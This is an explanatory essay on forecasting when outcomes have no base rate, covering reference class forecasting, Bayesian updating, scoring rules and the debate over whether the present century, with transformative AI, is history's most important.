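# How to reason about the future when no scenario has a base rate

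## What a base rate is, and when a forecast lacks one

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, usually given as a number or a probability. Most forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of the same kind. Those past cases are called the reference class. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers in the same city have had accidents.

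Some questions about the future have no past cases to count. Nobody has watched other civilisations build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or followed one through its next thousand years, so every proposed outcome would be happening for the first time. People still put probabilities on those outcomes, and some policy decisions rely on those probabilities. Most of the methods are adapted from tools that psychologists, planners and statisticians built for questions with good records. The tools work on those questions and are easiest to understand there.

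### A library over budget

Suppose a town plans a library and its architects estimate that it will cost £10 million. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compares estimated with final costs for public investments around the world, including 24 buildings that cost 36% more than planned on average. The town's architects may have excellent reasons for their estimate, but the architects of those buildings presumably did too. If the town takes the 24 buildings as its reference class, it should expect to pay about £13.6 million.

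Strictly speaking, a base rate is how often an outcome occurs within a class of cases, so an average overrun, which summarizes the whole class, is not one. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who studies large projects, reports on 172 completed roads. One in five overran its budget by more than 32%, so the base rate of an overrun that bad is 20%. A planner with a £100 million estimate who accepts a 20% risk of overspending should therefore budget £132 million. A planner who accepts a 50% risk needs only £115 million.

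### Where the outside view comes from

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained why the architects' figure tends to be too low. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how well other novels sold. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and they neglect distributional information.

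Neglecting base rates makes planners optimistic. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather allows work. If a project has ten independent ways to slip, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%, although each risk looks negligible on its own. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long similar projects usually take. Kahneman later called this the outside view, and used "inside view" for forecasting from the causes and details of the case.

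Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to keep the inside view but adjust it toward the average. In their worked example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type average 4,000. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that into a rough measure of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. They then set the forecast 60% of the way from the average to the publisher's estimate, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If the publisher could not tell good sellers from bad, his best forecast for every book would be 4,000.

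This method will almost never predict an exceptional outcome, and an expert might object to it for that reason. Kahneman and Tversky accepted the point, but answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, which in most situations does more harm. Their argument is persuasive for books, but less so when the exceptional outcome is the one that matters most and the situation will occur only once.

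Flyvbjerg turned the advice into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of completed projects, finds the distribution of their overruns, and places the new project in that distribution. The UK Department for Transport adopted the procedure in 2004. Its first recorded use was on a planned tram line in Edinburgh, whose promoters had budgeted about £320 million, including contingency. Reviewers adjusted the base cost using the overruns on past rail projects. They estimated that the line needed a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

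The procedure's accuracy is less settled than its spread through government suggests. Flyvbjerg and Bester cite a test on real projects in which it forecast both cost and time more accurately than the alternatives, but Flyvbjerg developed the procedure and is its main advocate. In *Reference class forecasting*, a review of the field, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues still count its validity and limits among the open questions.

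### What the Good Judgment Project tested

Better evidence on the outside view comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions. A typical question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most questions took between a month and a year to resolve. Kokotajlo (2019) describes the design and results in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

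A tournament needs a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. Forecasters who are confident and right score well, and nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability they do not believe. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It also encourages honest forecasts, but its penalty for false certainty has no limit, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then occurs can never make up the loss.

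IARPA used an older version of the Brier score that doubles the numbers, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The best individual in the second year scored 0.14. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, whose combined forecasts beat the control group's by 78% that year. Each year the project named the top 2% of its thousands of volunteers "superforecasters". About 70% kept that rank the following year, more than luck alone would produce.

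The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to an hour of training on base rates, common biases and averaging opinions. Training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, with a benefit in all four years. Trained forecasters could tag their explanations with the principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes was associated with better forecasts. Kokotajlo points out that questions with a good comparison class may simply be easier. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an hour of training helps, but weaker evidence that base rates caused the improvement.

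Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting cautiously with the inside view. The tournament could not test whether this advice works for distant or strange questions. In Tetlock's earlier study of experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Kokotajlo still thinks the habits are general enough to be worth copying, since people who did well on one type of question tended to do well on others.

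A superforecaster also told Kokotajlo that the organisers had chosen questions whose sensible answers lay between 10% and 90%, which leaves very small probabilities almost untested. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses a thought experiment to suggest how hard it would be to test them. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. For a 95% chance that F outscores G, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score. These numbers are so large partly because F and G are given different questions. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel and, by a rough calculation, tens of thousands of forecasts would be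 enough under the Brier score, which is still more than any human forecaster has made.

### One case, many classes

Any single case belongs to many classes, and those classes have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

A hydroelectric dam with an estimated cost of £1 billion is also a power plant and a public investment. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's table, the average overrun is 96% for dams (their text gives 85%), 36% for power plants and 39% for public investments of all kinds. The outside view therefore gives a budget of £1.96 billion, £1.36 billion or £1.39 billion, depending on which category is used. Most people would choose the figure for dams, reasoning that the overruns probably come from building in a river valley rather than from generating electricity. That reasoning is sensible, but it is a judgment about causes, which belongs to the inside view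 and does not come from counting past cases.

A forecaster who narrows the class still has to choose which class to use. Kahneman and Tversky describe the trade-off in their book example. All hardcover novels form a large but mixed class, while earlier books by the same author are the natural comparison but may be too few to cover what happens next. A class narrowed far enough contains only the case being forecast.

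Choosing a reference class is harder for political questions. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Tetlock observed that a forecaster could still use the base rate for failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Superforecasters often work out several such rates and combine them, which limits the error from choosing one class badly. Disputes over which class fits AI involve the same problem, but there is less agreement about which past cases are similar.

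### Moving from a prior to a forecast

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a starting probability with new evidence. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, one chance for against four chances against. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is a scenario's probability before the evidence is counted, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one scenario is true, divided by its probability if another is true.

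In the road example, the prior odds of an overrun above 32% are 1 to 4. Six months into construction, the contractor asks to redesign a bridge. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the projects with overruns that large had such a request by that stage, and 15% of the others did. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. An auditor then finds the accounts in order, which is half as common among the projects with large overruns as among the rest. That ratio is one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. Multiplying by both ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. News that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, however dramatic it is.

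The prior in this example was a base rate, but Kahneman and Tversky warned against treating the two as the same thing. A base rate comes from outcomes in similar cases, while a prior is whatever the forecaster believed before the next piece of evidence arrived. So a forecaster who has no base rate still has a prior and can still use Bayes' rule. The prior has to come from something other than a count, and the rule doesn't specify how to find it.

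### Degrees of precedent

Precedent is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are a nearly ideal guide to the odds on the next toss. For car accidents, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that an estimate might shift by 20% depending on which past data are used, which insurers can tolerate. Elections and other political events have looser precedents, and human extinction has none that a human could have recorded. People call events at several points along this range "unprecedented", which hides differences that affect how to forecast them.

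Scientists can estimate a base rate for catastrophic asteroid impacts, even though none has happened in recorded history. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises and extend the curve to sizes nobody has seen. They can separately work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. This method works because the system is purely physical and the same process sends both small and large rocks toward Earth.

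Other events are new as a whole but made of familiar parts. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear power plants, which no country had done as a national programme. He asked Flyvbjerg, who replied that he had no data on the subject. The official proposed using the cost overruns of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, and raising the estimate as experience came in. *The Uniqueness Trap*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, presents Flyvbjerg's reply as a mistake. It also reports a survey in which the managers of 219 IT projects rated how far they agreed that their project was unique. For all 59 projects rated seven or more out of ten, the researchers found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. One manager gave a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package that his company had already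 installed in nearly 1,000 other places, because nobody had yet used it in the Czech Republic.

Those managers' projects also ran further over budget, by about five percentage points for each extra point of claimed uniqueness. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the belief caused the overruns, though a correlation can't really establish that. But whatever caused the overruns, all 59 claims of uniqueness were mistaken, which is reason to doubt anyone who says a question has no precedent.

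Forecasters have several ways to handle new combinations of familiar parts. They can use a neighbouring class as a bound, as the Swedish official did. They can change the quantity, for example by comparing the percentage cost overruns of two novel products whose costs may not be comparable. Or they can break the event into pieces that have their own records. This last method needs care, because it is easy to keep adding ways for something to happen and very hard to say how unlikely each one is. Hickman (2024), in *How Not To Predict The Future*, recalls estimating whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of 2022. She listed the ways he might go (death, a coup, retirement, a change of title), gave each a small probability, and arrived at a 72% chance that he would stay. The crowd's forecast was 94%, and he stayed.

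This report is about the remaining case, in which every possible answer would be new. One example is the question of where civilisation will be in a thousand years. Growth might continue, level off for good, or end in a collapse from which nobody recovers. Empires have collapsed before, but a worldwide industrial economy never has, and none has lasted a thousand years either. In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of a cure for leukaemia as an "essentially unique" question, but there a forecaster had a starting point, because another year without a cure would have been ordinary. The asteroid and library questions also have at least one answer with a record behind it, and anyone who expects something else has to argue against that record. For civilisation in a thousand years, counting past cases does not by itself favour any answer.

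Even so, parts of such a question may have good records. The superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that the falling price of computing hardware is fairly easy to predict, but that the appearance of new technologies is very hard to predict.

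## Testing whether a scenario's strangeness counts against it

People often dismiss a forecast about the distant future because it sounds too strange. In daily life this instinct is usually reliable. When a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, a listener can doubt it without reading the business plan, because hardly any start-ups become that successful. The feeling of strangeness is a proxy for a low base rate. When no outcome has a base rate, it is harder to say what the feeling indicates, or whether it should lower anyone's probability at all.

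### Three futures for the galaxy

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), Holden Karnofsky argued that strangeness cannot settle which view of humanity's future is right, because every view is strange. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought there was a good chance that AI would set off an explosion in productivity by 2100, and that the resulting civilisation could soon send spacecraft across the galaxy and build settlements lasting billions of years. Reaching the edge of the Milky Way would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of an existing spacecraft, and he expected expansion to go much faster. The universe is already 13.8 billion years old and the galaxy looks empty. If he is right, people alive today are present at the start of the brief period in which it fills up. Karnofsky expected readers to reply that he probably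 had delusions of grandeur on behalf of the whole planet, and he had been sceptical for years for much the same reason.

A more cautious reader might accept that people will settle the galaxy one day, but think it will take 500 years. Karnofsky considered an even more conservative view, in which progress stalls, many civilisations rise and fall, and expansion begins only after 100,000 years, ten times as long as civilisation has existed. On a chart of the universe's history 2,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers about seven million years, so this view would look the same as Karnofsky's own. Today's people would still belong to a tiny early fraction of everyone who ever lives.

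On the "skeptical" view, expansion never happens. Settling other planets might be impossible in practice, or people might not want to do it, or they might die out first. Extinction would prevent expansion only if no AI survived, since a surviving AI could spread through the galaxy itself. Aliens might also already be everywhere but hiding, and leaving the energy of every visible star unused. Karnofsky gave possibilities like these a combined probability of more than 50%. But he thought near-certainty about them would require "wild" confidence about the limits of technology, or about what people will choose over thousands of years.

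Karnofsky also described two situations he would not call wild. People might have lived in a crowded galaxy with a long history and no empty stars left to settle, or in a world where space travel and computers never looked possible. Neither fits what people see. He thought the best explanation of the empty sky was that intelligent life is extremely rare. He said that signs of it elsewhere in the galaxy would move him a long way from his view, because whatever had stopped other species from spreading would probably stop us too.

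The argument is weakest in the sceptical case, because "wild" changes meaning there. Karnofsky uses the word for expansion as an event, but when he calls the sceptical view wild, he mostly means the confidence of the person who holds it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel remarked in the discussion under *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that calling a level of confidence wild mostly means calling it irrational. If expansion never happens, the future may contain nothing very remarkable.

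### When strangeness cancels out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives expansion this century a weight of 2, later expansion a weight of 3, and no expansion a weight of 5. She then decides that strange claims deserve a penalty, and divides every weight by 1,000. The odds of expansion this century against later expansion were 2 to 3. They are now 0.002 to 0.003, which is the same ratio, and her probabilities are still 20%, 30% and 50%. If s is the penalty and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of any two scenarios:

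(s × w₁) / (s × w₂) = w₁ / w₂

The penalty drops out for the same reason that news which is equally probable either way leaves the odds alone.

This works only if the penalties are equal. If she divides by 1,000 for expansion this century, by 500 for later expansion and by 100 for no expansion, her probabilities become about 3%, 10% and 86%. Garfinkel made the same objection to Karnofsky's argument, saying that even if every future is wild, it could matter a lot that one is ten times wilder than another.

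The list must also contain no ordinary scenario. Suppose the forecaster overlooked an ordinary future that deserves a weight of only 1, but no penalty. It would take 99% of the probability, and the three futures whose weights she divided by 1,000 would share the remaining 1%. So Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on his claim that the ordinary situations do not fit the evidence.

Philosophers of mind have a similar problem. In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2012) calls a view crazy if it contradicts common sense and nothing compels us to believe it. One of his examples is the view that the United States has a stream of experience separate from those of its citizens. He argues that some crazy view must be among the core truths about the mind. In *The Weirdness of the World*, he holds that every viable theory of consciousness and of the basic structure of the cosmos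 is bizarre, so bizarreness cannot be a reason to prefer one to another. He also thinks we cannot currently find out which is right. Forecasters are in a better position, because some kinds of strangeness vary between their scenarios.

### What people mean by strange

Sometimes a scenario seems strange only because it is unfamiliar. Machines that do science sound like fiction because most people first met them in fiction, which is little evidence about the machines themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and errors of reasoning, uses the term "absurdity bias" for trusting this feeling when one should not. Scott Alexander's essay *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* discusses the three situations that Yudkowsky lists. People may ignore a calculation from known laws. Most objects fall, for example, but anyone who can work out the forces knows that a helium balloon will rise. People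 may also ignore statistics that contradict a familiar rule. Or they may extend everyday patterns over a period too long for the patterns to last, which for Yudkowsky includes anything like fifty years. In 1913, Lee de Forest's accusers called him a fraud for selling shares in a company that hoped to send the human voice across the Atlantic by radio.

Yudkowsky goes further and claims that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call predictions absurd. That is probably too strong. The famous cases are predictions that came true, and they leave out the many absurd-sounding ones that failed. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 1% to every absurd-sounding claim beats one who always says 50%, unless more than about 15% of the claims come true. Unfamiliarity is therefore some evidence against a claim when a forecaster knows nothing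 else, but any real information about how the thing would work should quickly outweigh it.

A scenario can also be strange because nothing like it has happened before. This kind of strangeness still helps us choose between scenarios when one of them has a record. For example, anyone who says that college will be obsolete in ten years is arguing against several hundred years in which it was not.

Another way to separate scenarios, and probably the best one, is by how much they depend on unproven mechanisms. Garfinkel imagined a forecast in which self-replicating robots fly out at close to the speed of light, build spheres around all the galaxy's stars and use the energy to run octillions of digital minds. The process would start within thirty years, after people have moved their minds onto computers. Each part of this forecast depends on something that nobody has shown to be possible. If there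 were five such requirements, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole forecast would have a probability of about 3%. But denying that something is possible can also involve hidden requirements. Karnofsky points out that someone who says no computer could ever reproduce a mind has to believe that brains do something no machine can copy.

The last kind of strangeness is living at a special time. Garfinkel distinguished this "temporal wildness" from "structural wildness", the oddness of how the world works. Quantum mechanics is structurally wild, but that gives nobody a reason to believe their own century is a turning point. Karnofsky replied that he had meant the temporal kind.

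### How far ahead the forecast looks

Karnofsky's chart covers billions of years, but few people need to forecast on that scale. Over the next ten years, "little changes" is a plausible scenario with a long record. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for more than two centuries, and a forecast of no explosive growth (above 30% a year) would have been right in every decade of that period. On a ten-year question, then, strangeness does count against a scenario, and anyone who predicts upheaval has to argue against the record.

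Karnofsky largely accepts this in a companion essay, *Forecasting transformative AI*. He calls the argument from steady growth reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress will arrive by 2036. In 2021, even he thought the next 15 years would most likely pass without such AI. He gave it a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

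The record is less useful for predicting the more distant future. Two centuries of steady growth are good evidence about the next decade, weaker evidence about the next century, and almost no evidence about the next 100,000 years, if only because growth could not continue at today's rate for that long.

A question about 2100 falls somewhere between these cases. The conservative and sceptical views disagree about the year 100,000, but under both, no expansion begins this century and 2100 could be fairly ordinary. A forecaster who doubts that anything dramatic will happen by then does not have to choose between them, or count the strangeness of either against the forecast. Karnofsky conceded part of this when readers raised it, agreeing that the conservative view is in one sense significantly less wild than his own and that a reasonable person could prefer it for that reason. He still denied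 that this put an excessive burden of proof on anyone moving from that view to his.

### Whether extinction and stagnation are as strange as expansion

Stagnation and extinction both have loose precedents. For most of human existence, populations were tiny and technology hardly changed within a lifetime, so stagnation has been the normal condition of our species. Extinction is the normal end for a species, and a typical mammal species lasts around half a million years. Neither precedent fits a civilisation with computers and spacecraft very well, but galactic expansion doesn't have even a loose precedent, so it is the strangest of the three when judged by past rarity.

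Extinction also looks less strange by the test of special times. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today are not among the earliest of trillions. In *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen used this to argue that extinction is near. His argument assumes that people should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption.

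In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Harris works through an example. Suppose 100 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out soon, and 100 trillion if it survives. Suppose also that people alive now are among the 10 billion most important in either case, since they may be able to prevent the extinction. That puts them in the top 10% if humanity dies out, but in the top 0.01% if it survives, so their apparent importance is 1,000 times as probable in the first case. A forecaster who initially gave extinction a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) would now give it about 98% (odds of 1,000 to 19).

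An older doomsday argument relied only on the fact that we are early, and it has a well-known answer. If a history has 1,000 times as many people, the chance of being at any given position in it is a thousandth as large. But it also has 1,000 times as many people whom someone could be, so the two factors cancel if that person has no prior reason to assume they exist in the short history. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994) makes the related point that if the starting probability of a long history does not assume we are in it, our early position does not reduce that probability. Mogensen's version survives this answer because it adds a second coincidence, that we are important as well as early.

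Being important is a second coincidence, however, only if early people are no more likely to be important than late ones. If they are much more likely, being early already explains most of their importance, and the factor of 1,000 shrinks. Mogensen slightly favours a different conclusion, that people today cannot affect the risk of extinction and so are not so important after all. The 98% is best read as a warning about the method, but it does show that a forecaster who penalises special times cannot apply the same penalty to survival and extinction.

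### Turning "too strange" into a prior

The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present the hinge of history, and thought that the next few centuries would be the most dangerous and decisive that humanity faces. His idea led to the most careful attempt to quantify how much a scenario's strangeness counts against it, MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). MacAskill defines how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, instead of investing them for later. He tests the claim that people alive now are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

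MacAskill bases his prior on the self-sampling assumption. For example, before any evidence, the chance that a given person in Scotland is among the 100 funniest there is 100 in 5.4 million. By the same reasoning, the chance of being among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion if a trillion trillion people are still to come, and one in 100 million if only a hundred trillion are. In an earlier version of the argument, his 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he counted centuries instead of people and got one in a million or one in 100,000.

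A low prior alone doesn't rule out a scenario. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people believe what they see when someone deals the cards. But if the cards come out in perfect order, people suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a result "fishy" if it is improbable on the usual assumption but quite probable on another assumption that is not far-fetched. When someone concludes that they live at the most important time ever, the other assumption is that they have made a mistake. Such a mistake is plausible because current events are vivid, and people who want action on a risk have a motive to exaggerate it. The Chinese statesman Li Si made a similar claim more than 2,000 years ago, when he told his ruler that the chance to unite the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

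MacAskill then points out that raising the probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. He estimates that a randomised trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The case for a hinge rests on informal arguments about events that have not happened, and he cannot see how those could provide a ratio in the millions.

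The 2019 post caps the strength of the evidence more neatly. If people in at least one of the past 100 centuries would have had seemingly strong reasons to think they lived at the hinge, then the false-alarm rate is at least 1%, and seeming to live at the hinge has a likelihood ratio of at most 100. Early Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars all look like candidates. After adding general considerations such as today's fast growth, MacAskill put his own probability at 0.1% to 1%, and called that range made-up and unstable.

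MacAskill has another argument that does not use the prior. An altruist in 1600 knew so little science, and held moral views that now seem so wrong, that we should prefer them to have passed their money on to us. People in the future will presumably know more than we do, so they should be even more influential than we are. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this argument implies that the present is the most influential time so far, which is the kind of claim that is very improbable under MacAskill's prior.

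### Replies that favour early periods

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to MacAskill in the comments under the 2019 post. He thought that the conclusion depended mostly on the prior, and that the prior should not be the same for every century. Extinction and the permanent lock-in of one set of values can each happen only once. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so the chance that a given century is the decisive one should fall over time. Using a standard rule for events that have not happened yet, Ord got about 1 in 2,000 for this century, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. He preferred to count by people. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which gives a prior of about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different version of the rule.

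MacAskill objected that this rule's answer depends on when the counting starts. He also pointed out that it would have given the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. And if only three people were ever going to live, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although one of them has to be. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for superlatives like strength, only for events that rule out later ones. He admitted it was awkward that the rule, when applied by century, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened by now. But his main point needs only a prior that declines over time, and MacAskill agreed that early people deserve more weight, though the two disagreed about how much.

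Ord also objected that MacAskill's method would have us treat extinction or permanent lock-in next century as almost impossible before anyone has looked at the risks. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) argues against treating our position as a random draw from all observers. On that assumption, if astronomers discovered a galaxy-spanning society, people on Earth would be such an improbable sample that we would have to conclude that scientists had conspired to fake the data. Presumably somebody will live in the most important century, and Karnofsky similarly distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably convince those people that they do not.

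Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argued that if humanity has a vast future, the surprising fact is that we are so early in it, rather than that we are so influential, as MacAskill had thought. Early people could easily be influential, because a single disaster can wipe out a small population on one planet but not a civilisation spread across distant stars. If about 10% of all the people born so far are alive today, living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. So anyone who demands extraordinarily strong evidence that we are influential should demand almost as much evidence that we are early. Shlegeris thinks the random-draw argument mostly supports other conclusions, such as that the future is short or that we live in a simulation.

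Mogensen's 2022 reply disputes the arithmetic. MacAskill's prior assumes that the future population will be enormous, but Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live in the future. If N is uncertain, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion is the last. In that case N is 7,700, so this possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. That is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

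The correction supports Parfit's view much more than Karnofsky's. Nearly all the added probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, so it supports the idea that this is a dangerous time. The chance of being among the most influential people in a civilisation that goes on to fill the galaxy stays as small as before, unless early people have the kind of advantage that Ord and Shlegeris describe.

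The same issue came up in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. Garfinkel doubted that "all futures are wild" answers MacAskill's suspicion of error at all, since it does not make people better at judging their place in history. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a sceptic who accepts the conservative view already believes something wildly improbable, that we live just before the settlement of the galaxy. He argued that such a sceptic gains little by finding a flaw in the argument about this century, and would do better to look for one in the belief that people can reach the stars at all.

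Garfinkel put numbers on the reply by supposing at least a 20% chance that the most important century falls within the next 10,000 years and, if it does, a 1 in 100 chance that it is this one. The prior is then 0.2 × 0.01, or 1 in 500. Karnofsky said that sounded right to him. On these figures, Christiano's point removes almost all of the astronomical improbability, but the chance that the most important century is this one is still 100 times lower than the chance that it comes soon on a cosmic scale.

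### How much evidence Karnofsky would need

Karnofsky did a similar calculation for his own claim and gave a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in one sense or another. The range follows roughly from his other estimates. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at two in three, the chance that people then stop being the main force in world events at 50% or more, and the chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable galactic civilisation at 50% or more. Multiplying the first two gives 33%, and all three 17%.

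To set a prior, he noted that humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. He then revised these figures, arguing that a civilisation that has gone from farming to exploring the solar system in 10,000 years will not need a billion more to launch into the galaxy. If the launch comes within the next 1,000 centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when it happens.

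Karnofsky called the remaining gap about a hundredfold, but it is somewhat larger in odds. A prior of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999, and a probability of 15% is odds of 15 to 85. Moving from the first to the second requires a likelihood ratio of (15/85) × 999, or about 180. Reaching 30% requires (30/70) × 999, or about 430. Other priors from the debate give very different answers, though the comparison is rough because they concern slightly different claims.

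| Prior | Source of the prior | Ratio needed for 15% | Ratio needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill, a hundred trillion people to come | 18 million | 43 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | Karnofsky, lowest figure from human history | 18,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | Ord, counting centuries | 350 | 860 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky, revised | 180 | 430 |
| 1 in 500 | Garfinkel | 88 | 210 |
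| 1 in 20 | Ord, counting people | 3 | 8 |

The revised prior is a little too high. It assumes that a launch will happen within 100,000 years, although Karnofsky gives more than half of his probability to reasons why it might never happen. Halving the prior to allow for that doubles the evidence needed. The 180 is the figure to use for the claim about the galaxy. The 430 is not quite a fair comparison, because the 30% includes futures in which people lose control of events but nobody settles the galaxy.

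A ratio of 180 is high for informal arguments, but it is far below 10 million. Five independent trials of the kind MacAskill describes would give a ratio of about 240. Even with his cap of 100 on the evidence, a prior of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 9%, which is below Karnofsky's range but far too high to dismiss.

Part of the required ratio of 180 can come from facts that have nothing to do with AI. MacAskill considers today's rapid growth the strongest reason to think the present unusually influential, since a fast-growing civilisation is more likely to come across a decisive technology. If the launch is certain to happen in a century of fast growth, and growth like today's can last for only about 80 of the next 1,000 centuries, then fast growth is about 13 times as probable in the launch century as in the others. The rest of the evidence then has to supply a ratio of about 14 to reach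 15%, or 34 to reach 30%. Those two ratios double if the launch has only an even chance of happening in a century of fast growth. However, growth raises the probability of all 80 centuries equally, so any reason to favour this century over the next would have to come from evidence about AI.

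## Listing the scenarios and dividing probability among them

When all the scenarios are strange, their strangeness is little help in judging which is more likely, so a forecaster needs another way to compare them. She has to list what might happen and divide 100% among the possibilities. The wording of the list can greatly change the probabilities she assigns.

### Writing a list that works

Probabilities should add up to 100% only if exactly one scenario on the list will come true. A list of "AI transforms the economy" and "civilisation collapses" doesn't meet this condition, because AI could transform the economy in 2060 and civilisation could collapse in 2080. The list also leaves out a century of ordinary growth, in which neither would happen.

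The safest way to build a list is to ask a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the world economy grow by more than 30% in any year up to 2100? If not, did it ever shrink to less than half its earlier peak? If not, did it grow by at least 1% a year on average? Each answer either identifies the scenario or leads to the next question. Every future therefore fits exactly one scenario, unless one of the questions makes no sense for it, in which case it fits none.

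Every scenario also needs a date and a test for whether it has happened by then. Without a date, "AI transforms the economy" can never turn out false. The date should be the same for the whole list, because a 20-year probability for one scenario and an 80-year probability for another can't be sensibly added to make 100%. People with opposite views about AI should apply the test in the same way, which they could do with a growth figure but not with "society becomes unrecognisable".

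An exact test for whether a scenario has happened can leave out what people care about. Economic growth of 30% a year could mean general prosperity, or it could mean machines producing enormous amounts that benefit nobody. A forecaster who cares about the difference has to split the scenario and find a second test. Firms that write scenarios to try out their plans can define them less exactly, since they often don't assign probabilities to them.

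### Equal shares of what?

One way to divide probability among scenarios without base rates is to give each the same probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, which says that if nothing favours any of n possibilities over the others, each gets 1/n. The principle works well for dice because the faces differ only in their numbers, so swapping the numbers around leaves the problem unchanged.

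When a forecaster divides probability equally among future scenarios, the result depends on how she writes the list. Transformation gets 1/2 if the list is {transformation, none} and 1/3 if it is {transformation, stagnation, collapse}. If the list is {good transformation, bad transformation, stagnation}, the two kinds of transformation together get 2/3. The probability changes even though she has learned nothing about the world. She can't fix this by choosing the most detailed list, because she can always split a scenario again, for example by the decade in which it happens.

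Measured quantities have the same problem. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the chance that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. Picking both ends of the chord at random on the circle gives 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2. Picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

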